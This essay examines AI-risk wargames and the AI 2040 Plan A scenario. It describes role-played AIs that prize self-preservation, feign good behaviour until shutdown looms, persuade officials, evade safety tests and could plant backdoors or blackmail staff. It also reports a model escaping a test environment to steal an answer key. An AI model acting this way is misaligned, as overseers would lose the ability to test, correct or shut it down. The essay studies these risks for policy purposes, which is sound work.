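The AI Futures Project originally started the game in April 2027 of its scenario, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the weights and is running its own copy. The organisers chose that month because it was the last point in the story where their predictions felt anywhere near robust. They doubted that any government would step in forcefully before then, or that any company would soon be secure enough to keep China out. After that, they expected governments to consider extreme moves, but had much less idea which ones.

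The Montréal version starts in January 2028 with a slightly different AI. This AI works like a remote employee, matching the company's best engineers at programming and human experts in a growing range of other work.

The organisers probably chose the new date because AI has progressed more slowly than in the story. In April 2026 Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median for an automated coder, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The new date also fits the group's July 2026 estimate that events were moving at 75 per cent of the story's pace. AI 2027 came out 24 months before April 2027, and at that pace those 24 months become 32 and end in December 2027. The opening turns now fall in a US presidential election year, which a thoughtful player in the President's role ought to take into account. But the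 group's November 2026 forecasts are earlier again, so the organisers may have to move the start to an earlier date.

### One turn

An invented first turn, set in January 2028, shows how the players' choices affect one another. The AI's player has drawn a preference for the AI's survival over human welfare. The company's chief executive wants the AI to start designing its successor at once, but the safety team asks for six weeks of tests first. The President has heard that China wants to steal the AI's weights and offers the company guards and money if it keeps its lead, but China's player still orders the theft.

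Cooperating is a better option for the AI's player than attempting an escape. The AI works hard, behaves well and offers to run most of the tests itself when the chief executive asks how to shorten them. The President is pressing for speed, so the chief executive accepts. The tests take two weeks instead of six and find nothing wrong. The facilitator rules that the new guards cut China's chance of a successful theft to one in three, rolls a die and announces that the theft has failed.

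When the second turn begins in March, the AI is stronger. The President has a secure company that is still ahead, and the chief executive has a clean test report. Neither did anything foolish, but the President was thinking about China and not the AI, and fear of China shortened the tests, which helped the AI.

Something similar happened in a real session in November 2024, when the organisers still set the takeoff in 2026. Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI, describes it in *AI 92 behind the curve*. He acted as he imagined the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, would, and gave the safety team whatever it insisted on but no more. When OpenAI took its worries about the AI to the President, the woman playing that role was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. The government later merged the American AI projects into one. Altman tried to take charge of it but lost on a die roll, and Mowshowitz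 ended up playing Elon Musk.

That game ended well, which Mowshowitz attributes mostly to luck with the dice, which gave the AI a goal close to true morality. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but he thought it was too loose to work and that a misaligned AI would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

### Who has played, and how the games end

The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers, and journalists. Each session takes 8 to 14 people, so 30 sessions have room for 240 to 420 players, not counting games that volunteers have organised.

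Most games end with superintelligence. In some, governments fail to act and the leading company gains power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Every game has had cyberattacks, some have had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war. The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an interview with Kokotajlo, advertised that many of the games end with one person taking over the world. An official who attends to learn about AI takeover may therefore see a human take over with the help of an obedient AI instead.

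"Sometimes" and "a few" are not counts, and even exact counts would need careful reading because the dice affect them so much. Suppose the AI is misaligned in 70 per cent of games, and the humans stop a misaligned AI one time in four. The AI then takes over in 52.5 per cent of games (0.7 × 0.75). If the same players use dice that make the AI misaligned only 30 per cent of the time, it takes over in 22.5 per cent. The one-in-four rate is more useful because it depends on what the players did when they faced a misaligned AI.

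### Playing the misaligned AI

Adler played the AI in a session of about a dozen people and published his account in June 2025. His dice roll went badly for the humans. He had to play an AI that would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted, though it had no wish to hurt anyone for its own sake.

Players can learn more from this character than from a villain. Such an AI could behave well for months, because it would not have to choose until somebody tried to switch it off or replace it. Adler had to see the other players as that AI would, and he found this an interesting perspective on how a misaligned AI might succeed. According to the title of his account, the exercise changed how he thinks about AI risk.

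Adler also acknowledged that he is not a superintelligence, that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be, and that this gap widened as his character grew more capable with each round.

Mowshowitz drew a related lesson from taking part in the exercise. The human players all handed decisions to the AI, which did not have to trick them. It only had to seem helpful and well-behaved, because anyone who refused its help would lose to somebody who accepted. Players eventually decide to trust the AI, knowing that they will lose if it is misaligned, and he found the pressure to do so stronger than he had realised. He also concluded that people who want a good outcome need to avoid spoiling games they would otherwise win, as well as to rescue games they would otherwise lose.

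### A careful Washington and a careful Beijing

The organisers have also varied which government takes the danger seriously. One version resembles the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a long delay before superintelligence. In this version, the US government is much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In another version, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is worried and competent. It finds both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable, while everyone else behaves as usual.

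One person played in both. The humans won easily when Washington was careful, and the AIs won easily when Beijing was.

The player's explanation is that if talks fail, the United States can keep racing and probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China knows this, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not even get a trading partner like Brazil to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans. A careful China cannot threaten to race on in the same way. Even if it leads on safety and puts everything into catching up on computing power, it has nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that do not worry about takeover. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to do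 so.

The AIs in the second game won largely by persuasion. Every important person had an AI adviser, and the AIs used every quarrel among the humans to advance their own goals. The companies' safety tests checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided anyway, so they didn't detect that it was seeking power. The player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

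Two games are far too few to show that American caution matters more than Chinese caution. The AI's goals and the skill of the other players may have differed between them. The result also favours the kind of plan that the organisers recommend. The bargaining argument is more useful than the results of the games, because a China specialist can examine it without playing.

The second game also produced a smaller discovery that holds whether or not the rest of the story is plausible. Missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important even though nothing had happened there. If the world's stock of AI chips equals 24 months of Taiwan's output, one more month adds about 4 per cent. If strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, the same month adds about 17 per cent. This effect is easy to miss until somebody at the table has to decide what to defend next.

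### How realistic are the stories?

Beyond lessons of this kind, the organisers aim for realism. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, they say they want to build "the most plausible branch of the future we can" by having each player follow a character's incentives.

A single author has to imagine both the President's priorities and the company's, and will tend to let them serve the plot. In an exercise, the player acting as President can really be too busy to listen, and the company's player has to cope with that. Some of the players also work at AI companies and know how such decisions are made. Mowshowitz noticed that some events in his game seemed to depend on chance, while others seemed likely to happen almost regardless of what anyone did. If the same event keeps happening in games with different groups, that is some evidence that it is likely in reality, provided the groups don't share the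 assumption that produced it.

The games do share the scenario's pace. In Adler's session, AI abilities rose as fast as AI 2027 forecasts, whatever the players believed about takeoff. Most games end with superintelligence largely because this pace is set in advance, so the outcome is not evidence that superintelligence is near. The exercise is better suited to exploring what governments and companies would do if AI improved this fast, and people who expect much slower progress can still learn from that. But the pace also affects what players can do along the way. With five years instead of nine months, China might have found allies or caught up on chips. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, by the emergency-response group Sentinel, mentions that a team running AGI wargames found it laborious to vary the takeoff speed, the starting situation or the odds of misalignment,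 which are the settings an outsider would most want to see changed.

The players are not a random sample either. Adler and Mowshowitz had both reviewed AI 2027 before it came out. The Montréal organisers recommend the scenario as background reading, and the Munich group invited people who wanted to "hang out with cool nerds". Such players know what the scenario predicts, but they may know little about the people they are playing. The team Sentinel describes had no experts to play the Chinese government, and sometimes none for the US government or the technical roles. Mowshowitz, a well-informed blogger, chose not to focus more on alignment because he thought Sam Altman would not have done so, and that part of the game therefore reflects his opinion of Altman.

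Mowshowitz was also told that one game, played by people with something like a national security background, went rather hopefully in key ways. He wanted to know whether that would happen again. This is worth testing properly, because if it did, the gloomier endings would be partly due to the kind of people who usually play. Congressional staffers have also taken part, so the organisers may already be able to compare groups.

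Players can also differ in how they understand their task. Adler understood that the group hoped its choices would lead to a peaceful ending. Someone playing the President who hopes for peace will compromise sooner than someone trying to act like a particular president in an election year. The Montréal instructions ask for realism, so they are better if anyone will treat the result as a forecast. Researchers have tested elsewhere how well role-players predict real decisions.

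People have to play the superintelligent AI in the exercise. This can make the results too optimistic, because a real superintelligence might find better plans. An exchange about AI 2027 gives some support to this concern. A reader asked why Agent-4, the misaligned AI in the story, does not protect itself before the committee acts against it. It could hide a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leak embarrassing facts about the staff who want to restrain it. One of the scenario's authors replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, perhaps because their players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best they had received so far.

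But a human in the AI's role can also make takeover too easy. When the player claims that the AI has persuaded a general, someone has to decide whether it did, and no one knows how persuasive a superhuman AI would be. Mowshowitz found that when the AI became superhumanly persuasive greatly affected how the game went. He thinks AI must gain this ability at some point, because it could start by imitating the best human persuaders, notice every signal, take unlimited time to think, and rehearse the conversation against simulated people. At the conference where he played, he met people who expect AI to become very capable but think humans are already near the limit of persuasion. A facilitator who agreed with them would run a very different game.

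One reader objected to treating the AIs as a handful of players. The reader expected thousands or millions of separate factions, because copies of one model can have different goals if their users give them different instructions. A participant answered that in the Optimal China game the five largest factions held about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The leading company's own AIs made up a fifth of all AIs at the start and more than half at one point. This is a reasonable defence of simplifying, though the concentration of computing power was itself one of the organisers' assumptions.

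The facilitator ultimately has to make all of these judgements, with only a few minutes for each. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had played the AI Futures exercise for more than six hours and a similar game for an hour and a half, and guessed that they had learned about as much from each. In both, they wanted accurate responses to creative strategies instead of whatever the game master had time to improvise. Rolling dice doesn't solve this problem, because the facilitator still chooses the odds.

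The essay is about that shorter game, *The Endgame*, in which about 40 people play three rounds and only the game master's discretion limits what they can do. The essay's author, a game designer, found that players could not tell which moves were allowed, such as whether a company could simply declare that it was building chip factories in Texas. He or she proposes making every faction pay for its actions out of limited stocks of computing power, talent, money and other resources. Somebody would still have to decide what a chip factory costs, but the price would be in the rulebook, where an expert could dispute it before the game.

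### The online version

Around mid-2025, the organisers used *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* to look for a developer to build an online version, which they hoped millions of people would eventually play. Language models would play the other characters, so no facilitator would be needed. The organisers expected the online version to look and feel very different from the original but teach much the same things. One volunteer, who had found very little about the exercise's mechanics on the AI 2027 website, asked where to find a description.

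Sentinel has built a similar tool for catastrophes in general, a chatbot called grim. A player types an action, calls to a language model produce possible outcomes with a weight for each, the program picks one at random according to the weights, and another call works it into the story. This makes the facilitator's guess explicit, so that people can argue with it. It also makes games easier to repeat. In *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, Sentinel talks of running 5 to 100 times as many serious games. With that many, the organisers could change only the pace of AI progress, or only which government is careful, and see whether the pattern from the two China and US games holds.

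They would then be measuring language models' predictions of how presidents behave. The designer who wrote about *The Endgame* doubts that 50 AI agents could replace a room of people acting on emotion and mixed motives, and considers the people the main value of such a game. One reader of the organisers' announcement urged them to allow any mixture of humans and language models from the start. People could then still play the White House roles while an AI played the AI. A reader of Mowshowitz's account had already called it a missed opportunity not to have an AI play that part.

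## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario written to test a policy

AI 2027 ends well in only one of its two branches, where a committee pulls back at the last moment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recalls a strong criticism that it offered no practical way to reach the better ending. The AI Futures Project spent most of the next year on a reply, *AI 2040: Plan A*, led by Thomas Larsen and published in July 2026. It is also a long story with dates, but the AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

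Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that the authors assume the US government follows their recommendations, but everyone else has to behave believably. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their incentives and sometimes try to thwart it. He reports that Kokotajlo thinks of the plan as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a data-centre ban or a retraining scheme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A.

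### From the 2028 election to superintelligence in 2040

Little changes in the story before 2029. Congress passes an AI transparency law in 2027, but the companies go on racing. By 2028 the world's biggest companies are AI companies, and AI dominates the presidential election. The authors leave the winner open and give the new president five options:

| Plan | What the US does |
|---|---|
| D | Races to superintelligence as fast as it can |
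| C | Gives up a few months of its lead to make AI safer |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to gain time |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that both can verify |
| S | Shuts down the development of advanced AI |

Short stories cover the other four plans. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US will not let China check American compliance.

In the main story, the president chooses Plan A in 2029, about a year before the race would have produced superintelligence. A series of alarming new models has convinced officials that they cannot control events while the race lasts, and that slowing down alone would let China pull ahead. China's leaders also fear that things are moving too fast, and because they are losing, an enforced tie would leave them better off. Alexander lists this among the steps that took the most work to justify.

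Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the agreement as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Kokotajlo sets out its principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments forbid the fast takeoff that would follow if AIs did AI research unchecked. Companies publish everything about how they train their models, but conversations with customers stay private. Other companies and countries can catch up, so that no president or chief executive commands the only army of AIs. Both sides make the data centres they build after the deal easy to destroy, so that neither can use them to race if the deal collapses.

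The US and Chinese governments don't trust each other, so each has to see what the other is doing. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, all in the US, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most older chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and inspectors can trace many of the rest through sales records. "AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that a search would find 98.5 per cent of the older chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres with monitoring equipment that the other side's auditors can inspect.

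"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and trains the most dangerous AI it can. In the branch that follows this secret project, it has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, when the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of those are used for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of everyone else's research computing power. The scenario calculates that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which limits how long the slowdown can safely last. The record of arms control is another reason for haste, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

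AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while engineers convert existing data centres to serve customers but not train new models. It then resumes under a ceiling on AI abilities that the two governments raise together. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. Millions or even billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend. The copies may themselves be misaligned, so AIs from other companies watch them and people review anything suspicious. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, compared with the less than two hours Chinese spies needed in AI 2027.

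Meanwhile the economy grows so fast that governments cap its growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs, and everyone receives a yearly dividend, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons but continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs begin the takeoff to superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says the takeoff starts so soon for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long.

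### Asking what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* had explained why the group was writing a story. An author tests a proposal by asking, at each step of the story, what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story could gain by cheating and doesn't, the author has to explain why or change the story.

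Some proposals turn out to have little substance. Someone may call for democratic, multinational development of AGI with no idea who would build the AI or decide what it does. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy. When earlier machines took people's jobs, retraining made sense because there was other work to move to. If an AI can do all office work, and AI researchers then solve robotics, it can do the manual jobs as well. People may also pursue a goal without asking what comes after it. The writer Gwern asks what the US would do if it reached AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, sell China a licence or just enjoy the growth, and the goal of winning the race doesn't settle which of these it should do.

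Writing the scenario led the authors to change their plan. They wanted the US and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a robust pause would be much harder if the two sides could not check on each other, and that much of the technology for checking did not exist. So they added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story, and changed what they recommend that governments do now.

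Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years. The field is still small, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a planning workshop of about 40 people. Kokotajlo says a deal is possible without new devices, because inspectors could visit every data centre today and feel that the chips are cold. Governments could verify a shutdown this way, at great cost to the owners, but a ten-year slowdown with AI still in use needs the devices, because inspectors can't tell by touch what a running chip is doing.

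Many people propose making AI developers liable for the harm their systems do. *Scenario Scrutiny* adds such a law to AI 2027 and looks at the point where OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or give up its lead over China. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, because after a takeover nobody would be left to enforce the law. At most, liability prevents a few risky releases earlier in the scenario.

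Supporters of liability can reply that they had other dangers in mind. If criminals use an AI to attack a hospital, the courts will still be working afterwards, and a developer that expects to pay will take more care. The authors accept this, and also that a law can be worth having as part of a larger package. Courts would survive some cases of misalignment too. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. A developer that had to pay for such break-ins would have a reason to build stronger test environments. Liability may therefore help a good deal if smaller failures come first, though it does little in a scenario where no one can recover from the first serious failure.

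### What one good story can show

The authors chose both the story in which liability fails and the one in which Plan A works. A writer who controls every election, accident and breakthrough can make almost any policy succeed. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* therefore treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder has to submit with a bid. For modest proposals, it suggests also asking how much the author had to change the expected future for the proposal to make a difference.

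The authors admit that testing a policy with a scenario has several drawbacks. A story has to pick one path, so readers cannot tell which details the author is sure of or which ones matter to the argument. A busy official can read a list of principles faster. Writers may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. They think the biggest risk may be that people become attached to one story, since people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. The authors recommend footnotes, a short summary, outside reviewers, and policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

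*Plan A* exempts the United States, which makes most of the important decisions, from the equilibrium test. Alexander expects some readers to wonder where Washington finds the political will to use its new wealth well. The scenario's answer, which he calls an "excuse", is that trustworthy AI forecasters will guide voters and politicians. The test is also awkward to apply to real governments. A reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* objected that under a leader like Donald Trump, a televised insult from China's leader, Xi Jinping, could greatly change US policy without changing anyone's interests. The test allows for actors who ignore their interests if the story states the reason, but an author can nearly always invent one.

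Readers also have trouble telling the plan's goals from its predictions. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who critiqued the plan while the authors were writing it, calls it an optimistic forecast and finds it hard to tell which parts are goals. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about this. His rule is that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations, which a supplement lists. For example, the authors recommend a dividend that gives foreigners some share, but the smaller amount foreigners get in the scenario is a prediction.

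Players can test the plan better than its authors can because they are free to wreck it. By July 2026 the group had run about 100 exercises, and about ten of them began with the US and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the standard game, but the organisers had assumed the hardest step from the start. The failures are more informative. In one game, the governments limited computing power without requiring companies to publish their research. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment research made little progress in several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games like this. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and split the world with Xi.

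The day after publishing the scenario, the group posted *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions about whether the plan is feasible or even desirable. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He considers a major deal with China unlikely, a real slowdown by the companies unlikely, and total research transparency probably the least likely of all. If these three were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 37 per cent for a combined chance of 5 per cent, and about 58 per cent for a combined chance of 20 per cent. Since he considers all three unlikely, the higher estimate makes sense only if they tend to happen together, or if a deal with less transparency still counts. Both seem reasonable, because a government frightened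 enough to sign the treaty would also be more willing to restrain its companies.

### Would governments behave like this?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post thought the scenario left out the most tempting option, a government takeover of the AI companies. Both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas in 2028, but the government never takes this step. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. The reader pointed to past nationalisations, the former US ban on alcohol, and the Defense Production Act, which gives a president powers over private industry.

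Kokotajlo objects to one president controlling the AIs as well as to a few chief executives doing so. The principle of spreading AI widely therefore explains why the authors would dislike a takeover, but not why a president would hold back from one. In Mowshowitz's 2024 game, the government merged the American AI projects, so the group had already seen something close to the missing option.

The Chinese side has a similar gap. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader noticed that "AI 2040: Plan A" gives the President, Congress and the AI companies separate motives but treats China as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people much richer, but it might weaken Xi and his circle, who would have to sign it. A second reader answered that these leaders would otherwise lose the race and perhaps their lives. That is a good reason to sign only if they expect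 superintelligence soon, and the second reader thought they still saw AI as merely an important economic and military technology.

Ngo questions whether a race with China should be the centre of the story, because he expects other disruptions to matter. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing but thinks readers would dismiss a scenario without it. Larsen defends it as the way people in Washington talk. A participant in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspected that much of the document is too strange to persuade anyone who spends the day on ordinary politics. According to Astral Codex Ten, the division of the galaxies was moved out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers.

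### If the deal breaks down

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city and then building huge wooden structures to study it. The world keeps making chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the takeoff that followed could be far faster, and he asks how bad a tenfold increase would be. Companies will also have published algorithms that regulators then judge too dangerous to use, and Davidson warns that a country leaving the deal could use them almost at once.

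Plan A relies on the US and China being able to destroy each other's new chips if the deal breaks down. The US builds data centres in places like Mongolia and China builds them in places like Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Each side could also hold a kill switch for the other's chips. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes could not imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. Another reader put the capacity of Mongolia's power grid at about two gigawatts, only twice what one recent training run used, and an author replied that builders would put up new power stations as well. Kokotajlo thinks a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off, because scientists would have learned more about AI in the meantime. However, published algorithms would remain available even if the data centres were destroyed.

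"AI 2040: Plan A" therefore calls for progress to come mostly from more chips rather than better algorithms. Compulsory publication should help, since a company gains less from a discovery that its rivals can copy. But according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded on a podcast that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

Another reader used the same method, writing a scenario to show how regulators might fail. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias and about an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, there are signs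 that the technique makes AIs scheme more, but the President is occupied with other matters.

The reader guesses that regulators like these could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. The reader would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret stock of chips would then give its owner a bigger advantage. Kokotajlo, who shares some of the reader's pessimism, thinks Plan A would most likely fail because regulators approved a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* likewise calls conduct, not technology, the plan's weakest link. Nate Soares, of the AI safety institute MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

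Other readers reject the premise. The writer Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even for people who accept the technological one, and doubts the policies that depend on it. Mowshowitz also finds the growth figures too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. He accepts that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. He is right, because the plan would require large sacrifices to avoid a danger they don't believe in.

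Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story should probably have included serious regulation at home before the deal with China. China would be more willing to bargain with a government that had already restrained its own companies, and the US would have some protection if takeoff came early. In the story almost nothing important happens before 2029. That fit Larsen's median date for superintelligence, which was 2030, but in July Kokotajlo already gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The group's November forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before the election that is supposed to produce Plan A. Congress could pass one of the measures the authors list for the US alone without waiting for China or a new president. It would limit the share of computing power that companies may use for research, perhaps to 20 per cent, with the rest going to customers.

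## Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race

Plan A works only if the United States and China stop racing each other. In Intelligence Rising, a game under development since 2018, players take part in that race and can try to stop it. They run governments and AI companies. Nobody plays the AI, whereas somebody does in the exercise based on AI 2027. At the end, a die roll determines whether the AI the players have built is safe.

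### From free play to written rules

Shahar Avin, who studies catastrophic risks at the University of Cambridge, got the idea for the game in 2017 while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI that ended badly, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by his own research centre. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) says the game grew directly out of his argument for using role-play to study the future.

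In the early games, players picked their own roles, from presidents and weapons makers to advocacy groups and the UN. They could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, and 10,000 Chinese settlers about to arrive on Mars. Somebody had built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

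Most players wanted to play again. But no two games were alike, and each depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world. This made it hard for the designers to look for patterns, so they started writing rules. The first structured version came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. The designers built an online version the following spring because of the pandemic, and in-person games resumed in 2022.

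### How a game works

A standard game has four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Most games have 8 to 12 players. Each turn covers two years, and a game often spans ten to fourteen years, which takes four to five hours to play. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the team has spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game without success, though an abridged version takes about three hours.

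In each turn, the teams negotiate, and then each team commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything from a new tax to a naval blockade, and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. Teams can keep any of these moves secret. In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent it had assigned to a project. The later tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which in the game means either AGI or a collection of AI services with similarly far-reaching effects.

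The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, using each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. New AI products bring problems such as disinformation. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls if nobody deals with these problems. Every second turn includes an American election, decided by a dice roll that is adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

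An invented fourth turn shows how these rules work together. The US team faces an election, so it spends one action on aid for people who have lost their jobs and the other on visas for AI researchers. Alphabet and Tencent publicly promise to finish all known safety research before going further. Alphabet expects Tencent to cheat, so it secretly puts most of its capacity into the next level of the tree. Tencent keeps its promise. China's government distrusts Alphabet and uses an action to break into the company's network. The facilitator compares the two cyber scores, lets the Chinese team roll, and privately tells its players what they have found.

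In the fifth turn, China and Tencent give up on the promise and steal Alphabet's work. Both companies can now deploy radically transformative AI, neither has done the safety research, and each has good reason to think the other will deploy first. Both deploy, and each rolls for safety. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49 per cent (0.7²). With a third company it would be 34 per cent. One unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending, so the rules make a close race more dangerous than one in which a single company is far ahead, even if every company is equally careful.

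### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They leave out games that used a "policy tree", a feature the designers introduced in 2023.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it. Existing groups arranged the other 38:

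| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University courses | 7 |
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Half of these 38 games were for students or trainees. There is no category for governments, so any officials who played must have done so in games listed under another category. Nearly half of all the games took place in the UK and only seven in the US. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

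The findings are based on the memories of Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox, who between them had run all 43 games, some of them jointly. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form with the story of the game and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements, but they did this for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

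Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not facilitated any of the games, prepared a reminder for each of the other three from that person's own forms. Each then answered three questions alone: what decision-makers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how running the game had changed his views. Saeri then brought them together to group their answers and agree on a label for each group.

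Writing the lists separately was a good precaution because it kept one person's memory from influencing the others. But the three had been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The study also gives few numbers. It uses phrases like "most games" or "quite a few" and does not count how many games ended in catastrophe, so readers can't use it to work out whether safety pledges make catastrophe less likely.

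### What kept happening

The companies spent much of the negotiating time telling governments, sometimes including the rival government, how important safety was. But in the closing turns they cut corners, or tried to get governments to pay for the safety work so they wouldn't bear the cost alone. In almost every game the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the option to wait, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

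This is the most striking result in the study, because many of these players worried about AI safety in real life. But they may have behaved differently from a real company because they knew when the game would end. A team that waited in the last half-hour would probably never find out what it gained, unlike a company that waits six months and still has a business afterwards.

In quite a few games, the government in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually with a cyber operation but sometimes with troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this has made them more afraid of a war over AI. Without a promise that it will keep its independence, the side that is behind sees the other side's AI as a threat to its existence and feels justified in attacking. Fighting destroyed data centres and safety research, gave everyone a reason to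 deploy in a hurry, and never improved the outcome.

Players agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in only a few games, and cheating was common in those. Deals made in the last turns were especially weak. In the games that went best, players recognized the danger early, spent years building trust and set up strict verification, which is roughly what Plan A recommends. Pausing before AGI also often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators concede such caution may not be realistic.

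Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Players who had managed everything else well would discover near the end that a rival had a copy of their work. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a single successful theft could change who was ahead. The facilitators found build-ups of cyber power more destabilising than military ones, perhaps because hackers are easier to hide than troops and missiles.

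### What the rules contribute

For most of these patterns, Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rules involved. Some of the rules could produce much of the pattern by themselves:

| What kept happening | Rule that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies left safety until last | Safety work and faster progress compete for the same research capacity |
| The side that was behind attacked | Military and cyber power count towards winning |
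| Agreements broke down | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or cheat |
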